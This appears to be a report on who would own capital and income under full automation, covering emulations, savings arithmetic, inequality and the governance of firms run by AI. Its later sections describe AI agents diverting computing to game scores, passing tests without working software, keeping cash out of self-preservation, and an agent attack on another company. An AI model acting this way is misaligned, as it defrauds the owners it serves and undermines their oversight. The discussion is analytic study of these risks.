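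If customers insist on people for some jobs, so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead, and human wages rise with it. Hanson calls his estimates conservative because he mostly holds technological progress at its old pace. But he also ignores depreciation and assumes new machines are ready to work immediately, and both assumptions make growth look faster.

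*The Age of Em* goes further and suggests the economy could double every month or faster. Hanson bases this on how long a factory takes to produce its own mass in goods, and on past jumps in growth, since farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones and industrial economies grew much faster still.

### Where people fit in

People lose their jobs but keep their assets. In the book's chapter on humans, Hanson argues that because they own everything the new economy grows from, they could as a group keep substantial wealth in real estate, shares, bonds and patents. He expects their combined wealth to grow rapidly, at roughly the economy's pace, although their fraction of total wealth falls.

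In the book's introductory chapters, the emulations crowd into a few tall, hot cities where cooling and transport take up about half the volume. Humans live far away, mostly in comfortable retirement. They are legally free to live in the cities, but Hanson expects their limited means to encourage them to live elsewhere.

A typical emulation thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so the era might last a year or two but feel like several millennia to the emulations. People would have little time to change their habits, and would notice the new economy mainly through wages, interest rates, rents and new products. Hanson does not claim to know what comes after the era, and in his reply to a review by Seth Baum he says that this should probably worry people more than the emulations' superior intelligence. Someone who is 40 when the era begins might need her investments to support her for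 another 50 years, but the scenario covers only the first two.

### One household's savings

The family of four from the start of this report owns $600,000 of shares. Suppose these shares are spread across the whole emulation economy and grow as fast as it does. The table compares monthly doubling with the 18-month doubling of the 2001 model, at today's prices.

| Household | Monthly doubling, after 1 year | After 2 years | 18-month doubling, after 1 year | After 2 years |
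|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has $600,000, spends nothing | $2.5 billion | $10 trillion | $950,000 | $1.5 million |
| Has $600,000, spends 5% of it every month | $1.3 billion | $2.9 trillion | $515,000 | $440,000 |
| Has nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trillions look absurd because 24 doublings multiply a sum by almost 17 million. They measure purchasing power over things that emulations can make more of, so they would buy far less land than one might expect.

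A retiree who spends 5% of her savings every month becomes very rich in the faster economy, though her share of it falls by 71% in two years. In the slower economy, the same rate of spending exceeds her investment returns. If she instead spends a constant $80,000 a year while her savings double every month, all her future spending reduces her eventual wealth by only about 1%, because each month she sells half as large a fraction of her shares as the month before.

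The family's other assets do badly. Its $200,000 of bonds pay $8,000 a year, or $667 a month, and an investor who can double her money in a month would pay only about $667 for the bonds. The flat brings in $1,000 a month only while the tenants can pay the rent, and they have lost their jobs too.

Growth alone would not help someone who owned nothing at the start. Hanson, quoted by Baum, writes that people without a stake in the emulation economy are "likely to starve". They would depend on gifts or public payments, which could cost little. A single gift of $1,000 would pay $1,000 a month indefinitely if it doubled every month, but only about $39 a month if doubling took 18 months. Help would also have to come early, because wages could collapse before growth reached either speed.

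### When emulations save too

*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, predicts that human investors will do well at first, but that wealth will then flow to companies run by shrewder emulations. Emulations could also gain a share of the wealth by saving part of their wages. How much they can save depends on how far wages exceed subsistence. Bayesian Investor (2016), another reviewer, asks whether Hanson means 1% or 50% above subsistence, and thinks he hints at 50%.

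The difference is large. Suppose that people own everything at the start and reinvest all their income, that emulations' monthly wages equal half the value of the capital built that month, and that emulations save everything above subsistence. After 24 doublings:

| Wage relative to subsistence | Fraction of wages saved | Human share | Human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% above | 1% | 94% | × 16 million |
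| 50% above | 33% | 12% | × 2 million |
| Four times as high | 75% | 0.7% | × 115,000 |

Hanson expects wages to make up a larger fraction of income than they do today. Humans can still collect much of the emulations' wages by owning their hardware, power supplies and buildings, because an emulation near subsistence pays most of its wage to the owners of these.

Running faster makes saving less attractive to a working emulation. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar month feels like 83 years, so money that doubles monthly grows by only about 0.8% per experienced year. An emulation that discounts the future at 3% per experienced year would rather spend the money. A career of a hundred experienced years lasts about five calendar weeks, so savings from the first day slightly more than double before retirement. Humans experience only a month between doublings, so the same return is very high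 for them and gives them good reason to save.

Retired emulations are more serious rivals because, unlike people, who have to eat, they can cut their living costs by slowing down. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so an emulation that costs $1,000 a month at 1,000 times human speed costs $1 a month at human speed. If its savings double every month, $1 of savings earns enough to pay for its retirement, and it can reinvest everything else.

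Rapid growth helps people keep their share of wealth because it shortens the era, leaving them less time to spend. If people spend 1% of their wealth a month and retired emulations spend almost nothing, people's wealth falls by about a fifth relative to the retirees' over 24 monthly doublings of the economy. If each doubling takes 18 months, the same 24 doublings take 36 years, and people's relative wealth falls to about 1% of its starting level.

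### Who would own the copies

The table assumes that emulations keep their wages. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks they would start out as slaves. He argues that most people wouldn't regard them as human, and that their creators would choose which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. Hanson replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment for their copies or be killed against their will. He adds that slavery has been rare in history and that threats of pain don't make creative workers more productive. Caplan answers in Econlib (2016) that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked quickly and well in fear of death, and that workers who can't quit differ from those in Hanson's studies.

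Whether emulations are owned or free matters enormously for them, but less for the average investor. In the 2001 model, investors can recover the cost of making an intelligent machine either by owning it or by lending it money that it repays out of its wages. Competition should leave them a normal return either way. When a reader of the first draft objected that enslaved machines would make humanity an aristocracy living on their profits, Hanson (1998) replied that he saw no conflict with what he had written. Low wages also leave little extra for a slave owner to take. But small amounts add up over many doublings of the economy, and if emulations could own nothing, they could never build up a share of its wealth.

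### Whether the economy could double every month

Caplan accepts that people in Hanson's scenario would be "true rentiers", but in Econlib (2016) he writes that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month. He argues that zoning alone could prevent it, and that growth would also be limited by shortages of natural resources and suitable locations. The faster the economy grows, the faster it must overcome these obstacles. Even if emulations arrive, he thinks a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling is generous, and he would be amazed if they even doubled today's growth rate.

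Hanson replies that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry. By his count, growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice, and he argues that a city that removed its obstacles to growth could quickly dominate the world. This is a good answer to the claim that growth can't even double, but weaker support for a doubling time of one month. Farming economies took centuries to double and industrial ones take years, so neither had to grow faster than builders could put up a factory or officials could approve one.

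Hanson's historical projections also vary too much to settle the matter. In the 2001 paper, he warned of large uncertainties but cited a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he suggested the change was about a century and a half away.

Slower growth would not protect wages, because cheap copies would undercut workers at any growth rate. If emulations doubled the growth rate in the 2001 model to 8.6%, the family's shares would take about eight years to double. A worker with $20,000 in savings would earn about $1,700 a year from them. If Caplan is right, the scenario is therefore worse for people with few assets, who would lose their wages without getting the extraordinary returns.

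### Insurance against losing every job

In the book, Hanson advises people to diversify out of wages before emulations arrive. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says the change might take only five years once it begins, so everyone should already have assets or insurance by then. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes insurance that would work even if nearly everyone claimed at once.

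A fund buys shares, bonds and real estate from around the world and splits each $100 of assets into two tickets. The holder of one ticket gets the assets if automation suddenly takes most jobs by a set date, and the holder of the other gets them if it doesn't. Hanson suggests defining the event as a fall in labor force participation from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. If the job-loss ticket sells for $10 and the other for $90, a worker can spend $1,000 on 100 job-loss tickets and receive assets worth $10,000 at today's prices if the event happens. If it doesn't, investors who paid $90 get $100 of assets. The fund already holds everything it might owe, so unlike an ordinary insurer, it can't go bankrupt.

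Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but this buys only a single payment of $30,000, or one year's wages. Insurance that replaces the wage permanently is cheap only if automation also brings very high returns. At a 5% return, replacing the wage takes $600,000, which would cost about $6,000 a year to insure. If returns matched the 45% growth rate of the 2001 model, about $67,000 would be enough, and the premium would be roughly $670 a year.

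The trigger could also fail. Labor force participation includes people looking for work, so millions could lose their jobs without affecting it much. A decline spread over 20 years might not set off the trigger either. Workers could sell their tickets early if the event began to look likely, which would help those who lost their jobs first. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society, and Hanson answers that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. Hanson has recommended the idea for years and says he has not yet persuaded anyone to act on it, even people who say they are very worried about AI.

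### Which conclusions apply to other AI systems

The fall in wages doesn't require copies of human brains. Korinek and Suh's model has no emulations, and wages still collapse under full automation if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) derive a condition under which all income goes to the owners of capital, and they favor a tax-funded basic income in response. The household calculations also apply without emulations, since they depend on growth and ownership rather than on what kind of mind does the work.

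Other kinds of AI may displace people less completely. Hanson told MIT IDE that emulations are so similar to people that they are very close substitutes, and that an emulation much better than a person at one job is therefore probably better at most jobs. Machines that are very different from people could leave people with an advantage in many jobs. This would at least slow the loss of wages, though the advantage could disappear as the machines improved.

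The calculations about savings depend more heavily on emulations being human. An emulation wants leisure and a retirement, and can reasonably ask to keep its pay, but an AI model may want neither and let its owner keep all its earnings. We also cannot assume that an AI model would feel the gratitude or social ties that Hanson hopes would lead emulations to treat people as we treat retirees today.

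Hanson also assumes that emulations will arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability, so emulated workers will be in high demand for a time. AI software has advanced a great deal since 2016, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If software reaches human ability first, emulations may never dominate the economy, and people would instead be investing in machines whose abilities and goals are much harder to infer from human experience.

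## Which people would hold the capital

Humanity could own all the capital in an automated economy even if most people owned none of it. The income identity adds up everyone's property, so total human income is the same whether a billion families own the shares or only one does.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first gave 0.83 for wealth but replaced that figure after the UBS report it came from went offline, so the second decimal is not very reliable. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

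Shares, which stand to gain most from automation, are even more concentrated. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded stock, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half hold 1%. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. The true figure is probably higher because holdings within the top 1% are very uneven. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

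The top 1% held 31.7% of all American wealth in the third quarter of 2025, or $55 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). That was nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?*, puts the top 0.1% at 15% and the bottom half at less than 3%. (He gives the top tenth 59%, whereas Bloomberg's figures imply about two thirds, although both rely on Federal Reserve data.) Spread over about 340 million people, with households of equal size in every group, these shares come to roughly:

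| Americans | Share of wealth | Wealth per person | Yearly income at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 15% | $77 million | $3.8 million |
| Richest 1% | 32% | $16 million | $810,000 |
| Poorer 90% | 32% | $180,000 | $9,000 |
| Poorer half | under 3% | under $31,000 | under $1,600 |
| Everyone, if divided equally | 100% | $510,000 | $26,000 |

If capital were divided equally, a family of four would receive about $100,000 a year, more than the family at the start of this report receives. Under the current distribution, a family in the poorer half would receive about $6,000, including a 5% return on its home, which it would not receive in cash.

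This report's best global comparison is still Milanovic and Ranaldi's finding that 73% of people in the countries they cover had almost no capital income in 2020. The richest have moved further ahead since then. CBS News reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk was worth $668 billion, and that Oxfam found billionaire wealth had grown three times as fast in 2025 as it had on average over the previous five years. Musk's fortune equals at least an eighth of everything the poorer half of Americans own.

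### How the gaps would compound

If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be exactly as unequal as wealth, and the American income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. But poorer people hold much of their wealth in houses and richer people in shares, so Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure and give 0.95 as an illustration. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

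Inequality would stay at that level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel doubt the last two conditions most. Rich people have historically saved more than poor people. Even if that changed, anyone who kept saving more than others would eventually be among the richest.

The rich can also earn higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs. Investigating a private company properly may cost $100,000, which is worth spending on a $100 million investment but not on a $10,000 one. Piketty found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. Even if AI made such research cheap, extreme inequality would give companies less reason to sell shares to the public,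 since small savers would have little money to invest.

Differences in saving and returns reinforce each other. Suppose one family has $500,000, earns 8% a year and spends 6% of its wealth, while another has $50 million, earns 11% and spends 2%. The second family starts out 100 times as rich. After 50 years, the first has about $1.3 million and the second $3.7 billion, or about 2,800 times as much. If both earned 8%, the second would still end up about 680 times as rich.

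In today's economy, wages help limit the concentration of capital, because saving by the rich raises wages and lowers the return on capital. Workers therefore gain from other people's saving even if they save nothing themselves. Under full automation, they would lose this gain because they would earn no wages.

Once AI systems start the new companies, old fortunes would shrink mainly when heirs squandered them, and families could guard against that with trusts. Foundations could also grow, even though American law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets a year. At a 15% return, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by 10% a year.

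Bond and Kremens find that people may divide into owners and workers even if everyone is equally thrifty, because financial frictions (obstacles to borrowing and investing freely) are enough to cause the split. They favor a basic income in response to full automation.

A simple example shows how a friction could do this. An automated workshop costs $100,000 and returns 15% a year, and a bank will lend four fifths of the price at 5%. A buyer therefore needs $20,000 of his own, and would earn $11,000 a year after interest. Someone with only $10,000 leaves it in the bank, where it earns $500 a year. If he spends none of it, he needs about 14 years to reach $20,000. A worker who also started with $10,000 but could save $7,000 of her salary each year would get there in less than two. The barrier would matter much less if small savers could pool their money and buy workshops together.

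### Countries without a way to catch up

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries had many workers who produced little because they lacked equipment and know-how, both of which could be imported. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that poor countries can no longer catch up this way once machines can replace workers, because a large workforce is then no longer an underused resource.

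Suppose a rich country has $400,000 of capital per person, earning 5%, and wages of $40,000. A poor country has $20,000 of capital per person, earning 10%, and wages of $6,000. Income per person is $60,000 in the first and $8,000 in the second, a ratio of 7.5. Full automation then removes the wages and raises the return to 20% everywhere. Income becomes $80,000 in the rich country and $4,000 in the poor one, a ratio of 20. The ratio stays at 20 if both countries reinvest the same fraction of their income.

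The poor country could still become much richer in time. If its capital grew by 10% a year, its income would pass the old $8,000 after a little more than seven years. But in the meantime, people living on $4,000 can't easily reinvest half of it.

Investors might build robot factories there anyway, since the factories would need no skilled workers. Output could then catch up while income did not, because the profits would belong to foreigners. The government could tax the factories, but investors put new money elsewhere when taxes rise, and they can do so faster when returns are high. Trammell and Patel calculate that if two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, the other will have twice as much capital after about a decade at a 5% return, but after one year at a 100% return.

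Oil or minerals would help a few countries. But natural resources bring in only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

### Would a wage or a public payment be enough?

If Albrecht is right to doubt that labor's share of income will fall to zero, people without property could still earn a living, which they could not do in the outcome Trammell and Patel describe.

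But wages alone would not prevent extreme inequality. Suppose capital receives 70% of income, with a Gini of 0.75, and wages make up the rest, with a Gini of 0.4. If the same people rank highest in both, the overall Gini is about 0.65, slightly above South Africa's record. Perfectly equal wages would lower it only to about 0.53. AI might make wages more equal. In an experiment Barr describes, it cut the time professionals needed for writing assignments by 40%, and those who had done worst without it improved most.

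Albrecht also argues that Trammell and Patel's remedy, a high and progressive tax on capital, would hurt workers for as long as people still work. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax, and machines lose 10% of their value a year. With a 50% tax on the net return, machines must earn 18% before depreciation instead of 14%, so people build fewer of them. In the standard model, with an exponent of one third for capital, wages fall by about 12%. Even if the government gives workers all the revenue, they end up about 2% worse off than before the tax. A worldwide tax would have the same effect, because savers can escape it by consuming more and saving less.

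This is a good argument against relying on the tax too early. Under full automation, though, there would be no wages left for the tax to reduce. It would slow growth instead, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. For example, with a return of 15% and a discount rate of 5%, a tax of a third of the return could cut the growth of owners' wealth from 10% to 5% a year. People without property might accept slower growth in exchange for an income.

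Barnett and colleagues expect governments to provide the income. In developed countries, public social spending has risen from less than 10% of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35% now. Wealthy people presumably disliked much of this increase but failed to stop it. Machines also made child labor unnecessary, and societies then came to see it as wrong. Barnett and colleagues think the same could happen to work in general.

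The trend would have to continue even though the wage taxes that now pay for much of the spending would be gone and nobody would need voters' labor. If it does, it would reduce poverty much more than inequality. Suppose the state taxes all income at a flat 25% and distributes the revenue equally. Someone who owns nothing would receive a quarter of the average income, which is two and a half times today's average if output per person has grown tenfold. But the Gini coefficient would fall only from 0.95 to 0.71. A 35% tax would lower it to 0.62, and reaching today's 0.42 would require a tax of about 56%.

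So even if Trammell and Patel are right about inequality, Barnett and colleagues can also be right that most citizens of rich democracies would be much better off. Social spending has done little to spread ownership. Bloomberg Government reports that the richest Americans' share of wealth is the highest since the Second World War, after decades of growth in the welfare state.

Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance to citizens of high-income democracies. Their own example of Qatar shows why the limit to citizens matters, since Qatar denies most benefits to the migrants who do most of the work. Rising spending within countries is also no evidence that rich countries will support people in poor ones, where most people without capital live.

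### Does it matter who owns the machines?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why anyone should care who owns the robots if the robots can satisfy every material desire. He thinks Trammell and Patel are really worried about envy. He argues that if people still envy each other when material goods are plentiful, they will also still want the company and work of other people, and that desire will create jobs.

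Being able to make something for everyone does not mean that everyone gets it. Even if robots can build a house for $500, a person with no money can't buy one. The owners or the state would have to give her the money or the house. Thompson's question is much stronger for people who have at least a small income. Trammell and Patel also have a reason other than envy to care about ownership, since they fear that concentrated capital would bring concentrated political and military power.

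Thompson also doubts that today's property law would survive machines this capable. That may well be true, but losing that law would threaten families who rely on small shareholdings as much as it would threaten people with large fortunes.

Scott Alexander set out the case for a permanent class of trillionaires in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, then gave eight reasons to doubt it. One, which he considers quite likely, is that voters who tolerate billionaires today because growth seems to need them would tax immortal, unemployed ones until their fortunes shrank. He also considers whether large families would divide fortunes, as they used to, but doubts that this would reduce them much. The arithmetic supports him, because if each parent has four children and a generation lasts 30 years, a fortune has to grow by only about 4.7% a year for each heir to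 be as rich as the parent.

Alexander also imagines a world in which everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half the payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spends everything still has only the payment. Saving would then matter a great deal among ordinary people, even if neither friend caught up with a trillionaire. The example depends on small savers getting the same return as large ones, which Trammell and Patel dispute. If small savers' money grew only tenfold, the $25,000 would become $250,000.

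In a later post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and unlimited plenty. He jokes that the worst outcome even in that case is to be given a moon by an AI founder who has pledged a tenth of his wealth to charity. The joke assumes that the founder keeps his pledge, which gives people a weaker claim than a share or a legal right to a payment would. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander grants that inequality in money could be permanent even if everyone is richer than today, and that people might resent a neighbor's "20% bigger moon". Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion, but Alexander is much less troubled by it.

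### What spreading the claims would require

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the economist James Meade feared that automation would leave a few very rich owners and a mass of workers competing for low-paid jobs, many as servants. Part of his answer was a "property-owning democracy", in which the state spreads property itself as well as the income from it. Heavy taxes on large gifts and inheritances would encourage the rich to divide their fortunes among people who own little, and other measures would help small savers build up capital. Meade's small savers had wages to save from, but people would have none after full automation, so someone would have to give them their first shares.

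Growiec and colleagues conclude that in the long run only policies that affect the ownership of capital, or the income from it, will reduce inequality. A tax on AI software could raise a lot at first but would matter less as software's share of income fell. A public payment must rise with capital income to remain important. If the economy grows by 10% a year, a fixed $7,500 payment falls to less than a tenth of its original share of output within 25 years. If the state gives people shares instead, it must prevent them from trading those shares, or ownership will become concentrated again. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* makes the same point about a scenario in which people trade their claims to distant galaxies, and calls tradability "a design choice, not a law of nature". A ban on trading could also hurt the people it protects, since someone who urgently needed $50,000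 for an operation could not raise it by selling her shares.

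## Whether a firm run by AI would pay its owners

A family that never sells its shares still receives only what the company pays out, minus fees and taxes. Suppose a company rents out computing from a data center it owns. Of every $3 customers pay, $2 goes to electricity, repairs, management and new chips, and $1 is profit. The table shows how much of that $1 reaches the family, using made-up but ordinary rates.

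| Step | What is left | Who could take more | What stops them today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company collects its revenue and pays its costs | $1.00 | Managers who overpay themselves or firms they own | Courts, auditors, competitors |
| It pays 21% tax on its profit | 79 cents | The state | Voters, and investors who can go abroad |
| Managers keep 39 cents to invest | 40 cents | Managers who want to run a bigger company | Shareholder votes, takeovers, lenders |
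| An index fund deducts its fee | 38 cents | The fund company | Cheaper funds |
| The family pays 15% tax on the dividend | 32 cents | The state | Voters |

The state collects about 27 cents in all and might return some of it as a public payment. The 39 cents that managers keep still belong to the shareholders and should raise later dividends if the managers invest them well. If the managers spend the money on a data center nobody needs, the shareholders lose it even though nobody has stolen it. Managers can also use the 40 cents to buy back shares. Owners who sell get cash, while the rest get a larger part of the company instead.

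### Owners who don't run the company

Adam Smith doubted in 1776 that managers would watch over other people's money as carefully as their own. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed how far ownership had separated from control. They listed the largest shareholders of big American companies and found that the top managers often owned very little of the firms they ran.

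Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, describe four ways managers can fail owners: by being lazy, spending company money on their own comfort, expanding the company to gain power, or stealing its wealth. Berle and Means worried most about theft, because owning a few shares does little to discourage it. A manager with 2% of the shares who spends $1 of company money on a nicer office loses 2 cents as an owner, which may be more than the office is worth to him. If he moves the dollar into his own bank account, he gains 98 cents. Berle and Means concluded that only the law could prevent such theft.

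Ma and Shleifer explain that shareholders get dividends because their votes let them replace managers who pay nothing. But one household's votes have very little effect. Suppose a family has $30,000 in a company worth $1 trillion, and the managers are about to waste $10 billion. The family would lose $300, and its votes would almost certainly not change the result, so it has little reason to spend a weekend reading the accounts. *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall* calls such owners "rationally apathetic" and notes that those who vote at all usually vote as the company recommends. A family that did read the accounts would still struggle to tell a bad investment in chips from bad luck, since the managers know the business far better.

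A takeover can solve the problem, because whoever buys most of the shares gets most of the votes. In the 1980s, 143 of the 500 largest American companies lost their independence, many of them in takeovers that replaced the managers. Without a takeover, a small shareholder can do little except sell. Dissent's *The Corporation in America* describes the fear of losing shareholders' confidence as a very imperfect restraint on managers.

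Yet investors have usually got their money back, often with a good return. Ma and Shleifer credit this largely to the law, at least in the United States. In much of the rest of the world, a dominant shareholder controls the typical large company and may take small investors' share of the profits. Countries that protect investors poorly tend to have smaller stock markets. So a family can live on dividends without understanding the companies it owns, as long as courts punish managers who steal.

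### When AI systems manage, audit and advise

An AI manager might be more honest than a human one because it has no use for perks such as a private jet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents can act against their owners' wishes even though they have no interests of their own. One reason is that owners can't write down everything they want. An agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved, and a manager told to raise this year's profit may put off repairs. Another reason is that the agent acts on information its owner never sees and might have rejected.

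*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) expresses more doubt that AI agents lack interests, arguing that custom training rewards have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging. An AI manager with such a goal would have a reason to keep cash in reserve even if the company's owners preferred a dividend.

The opposite view is that owners will need to trust managers less. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that owners leave decisions to managers because nobody can plan for every surprise. If a computer can work out the right decision, managers' discretion is worth less. The law could then focus less on managers' judgment and more on protecting the property itself, as it does with trusts. This could work for a company that only rents out computing and pays out half its profit under a fixed rule. The argument is less convincing for a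 company that has to invent new products, because the right decision there is hard to specify even afterwards.

Owners would have to replace some of their present methods of control. Bonuses, reputation and the threat of prison work on people who want money and freedom, but may have no effect on an AI system without those desires. However, owners could test an AI manager in thousands of simulated situations before giving it the job, which no human applicant would accept.

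They would also need auditors that don't make the same mistakes as the manager. If two auditors each miss 5% of false entries, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of them. If the second is a copy of the first, the two together may still miss about 5%. Boards of directors already face a mild version of this risk. According to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directors use AI to get through their board papers and even to draft challenging questions for meetings. If the same system also wrote the papers, the questions might not expose its errors. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's best interests, but courts rarely hear cases about it.

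### How much AI agents might divert

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which households own firms and each firm lets an AI agent decide how to use its computing capacity. The agent puts some of it into the firm's work and diverts the rest to raising a score that is worth nothing to the owner. For example, it might get software through a test without making the software work. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximizes:

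**m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)**

Here *b* is the capacity it diverts, ψ is the weight it gives the score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score. The factor *m* is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm at once. The probability of this disaster is 1 − e^(−ξX), where *X* is the total capacity that all agents divert and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

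Market prices limit this diversion to some extent. If all the agents divert more computing, firms have less useful computing for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor and scarcer computing make each remaining hour of useful computing more profitable. Since the agents also care about profit, they then have more reason to return computing to useful work.

The risk of a shared loss weakens this restraint, because a disaster destroys profit but not the agent's score. Suppose the agent can use the next hour of computing to earn the firm $10 or to raise its own score by an amount it values as much as $8 of profit. It chooses to work for the firm. But if diversion elsewhere creates a 30% chance that a disaster will wipe out the firm's income, the expected profit falls to $7, and the agent diverts the hour too.

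Diversion can therefore be self-reinforcing. In one of Pinter's examples, agents in the same economy can end up diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect each other to do. The chance of a common loss is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. The example is deliberately extreme, in that a common loss destroys 99% of output.

Pinter cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, as a real example of harm spreading beyond the firm that deploys the agents. A failure could also spread through shared computer systems without any agent intending harm. In a simulation of what follows a loss of 20% of income, people have less to invest, so firms have 20% less AI capacity in the next period. Useful computing is then scarcer and more valuable, agents divert less, and the risk of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%.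 The risk rises again as people rebuild.

Owners can make matters worse by investing, because each ignores that more AI capacity means more diversion and a higher risk for everyone. In one example, they install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries, the result can be reversed, since expanding one can make useful work in the other more profitable. Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make the score harder to fake. If all firms check more, people may not be better off, because useful production expands, wages rise and useful computing becomes less profitable. But moving a little money from new capacity to checking does make people better off.

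Full automation would remove the wages that provide much of the restraint on diversion. When Pinter lowers the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55%, diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because computing can do more useful work. But the restraint from falling wages weakens. If no task needed people and output were proportional to useful computing, an hour of useful work would earn the same however much the agents diverted, and this restraint would disappear. Scarce land or price differences between industries might partly replace it.

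To gauge the likely size of the problem, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible numbers, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and that the chance of a common loss in any year would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. Even if dividends fell in proportion to diversion, a family that expected $30,000 a year would lose at most about $2,000 of it. At the highest of these risks, someone who lived on dividends for 50 years would have a roughly even chance of experiencing at least one common loss, which would take 18% of total income. Some of the models' worse scenarios imply a yearly risk of 68% or 83%. These numbers are not data, and AI models may not be the best judges of how far AI systems can be trusted.

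All income in this economy still goes to people, because the computing that agents divert is wasted and doesn't make them richer. Owners would do worse if agents invested what they took. Suppose capital returns 15% a year, agents take 5% of the return on people's capital, and everyone reinvests everything. Agents would then take only 0.75% of people's wealth each year, but people's share of all capital would fall to about 72% after 50 years and to half after about 106 years.

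### Investors whom firms don't need

Managers who want to sell new shares next year have a reason to treat this year's shareholders well. Ma and Shleifer list this need to return to investors for money among the things that restrain managers, and automation could weaken it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, the economists Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman work out when automation can pay for itself. They call AI and robots that do workers' tasks "artificial labour", because they work like people but their owners can build more of them. Automation reaches breakaway when:

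**saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labor income ≥ cost of maintaining the machines and automating further**

Suppose an economy produces $100 million, of which $30 million goes to capital, $20 million to artificial labor and $50 million to workers. Owners receive the income from capital and artificial labor and save 40% of it, or $20 million. Continuing to automate costs $24 million, so the other $4 million has to come from workers' savings. If artificial labor's income later rises to $50 million and workers' income falls to $20 million, owners save $32 million, which more than covers the $24 million.

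Breakaway can happen while people still do much of the work, because it depends on who saves rather than on what machines can do. It lasts only if each further step in automation brings in enough extra saving to cover any extra cost. Investors may also stop relying on workers' money before they have to. If outside money costs more to raise and switching away from it takes time, they expect wages to fall and so start cutting back on it while it is still worth having.

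Breakaway makes workers' savings unnecessary, but people who own shares may still be paying for the machines, because dividends that a family reinvests count as saving from capital income. Whether a particular firm needs their money depends on how fast it wants to grow. A firm with $100 million of capital and a 15% return earns $15 million a year. It can reinvest $10 million to grow by 10% and pay out the other $5 million. To grow by 20%, it has to reinvest all its earnings and raise another $5 million, and whoever provides that money can ask for a board seat or a better price.

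The young, fast-growing firms would therefore have to offer outsiders decent terms for the longest time, while an established firm could ignore outsiders. Its existing shareholders would keep their votes and their right to sue, but their threat to sell would matter less. A low share price hurts managers who own shares or need to issue more, and an AI manager might do neither. Lenders would also have less influence, because a firm that can fund itself doesn't have to borrow. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with plenty of cash and few good projects tend to waste it, and that debt forces them to pay it out.

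That leaves votes and lawsuits, which protect owners only if courts will enforce them against the firm. Berle and Means had reached much the same conclusion about human managers. They thought the need to raise money did restrain managers, but too weakly to rely on.

### Signing property away

People could also lose their property through contracts that contain no lies, even if the courts worked perfectly. Suppose a company offers a family $60,000 a year for life in exchange for shares worth $600,000. The shares pay only $30,000 a year in dividends, so the offer doubles the family's income. But if dividends grow by 10% a year, the shares would pay more than $60,000 a year after eight years and about $200,000 after 20, and the children would inherit them. If investments return 15% a year, the promised payments are worth about $400,000, so the family has given up a third of its wealth.

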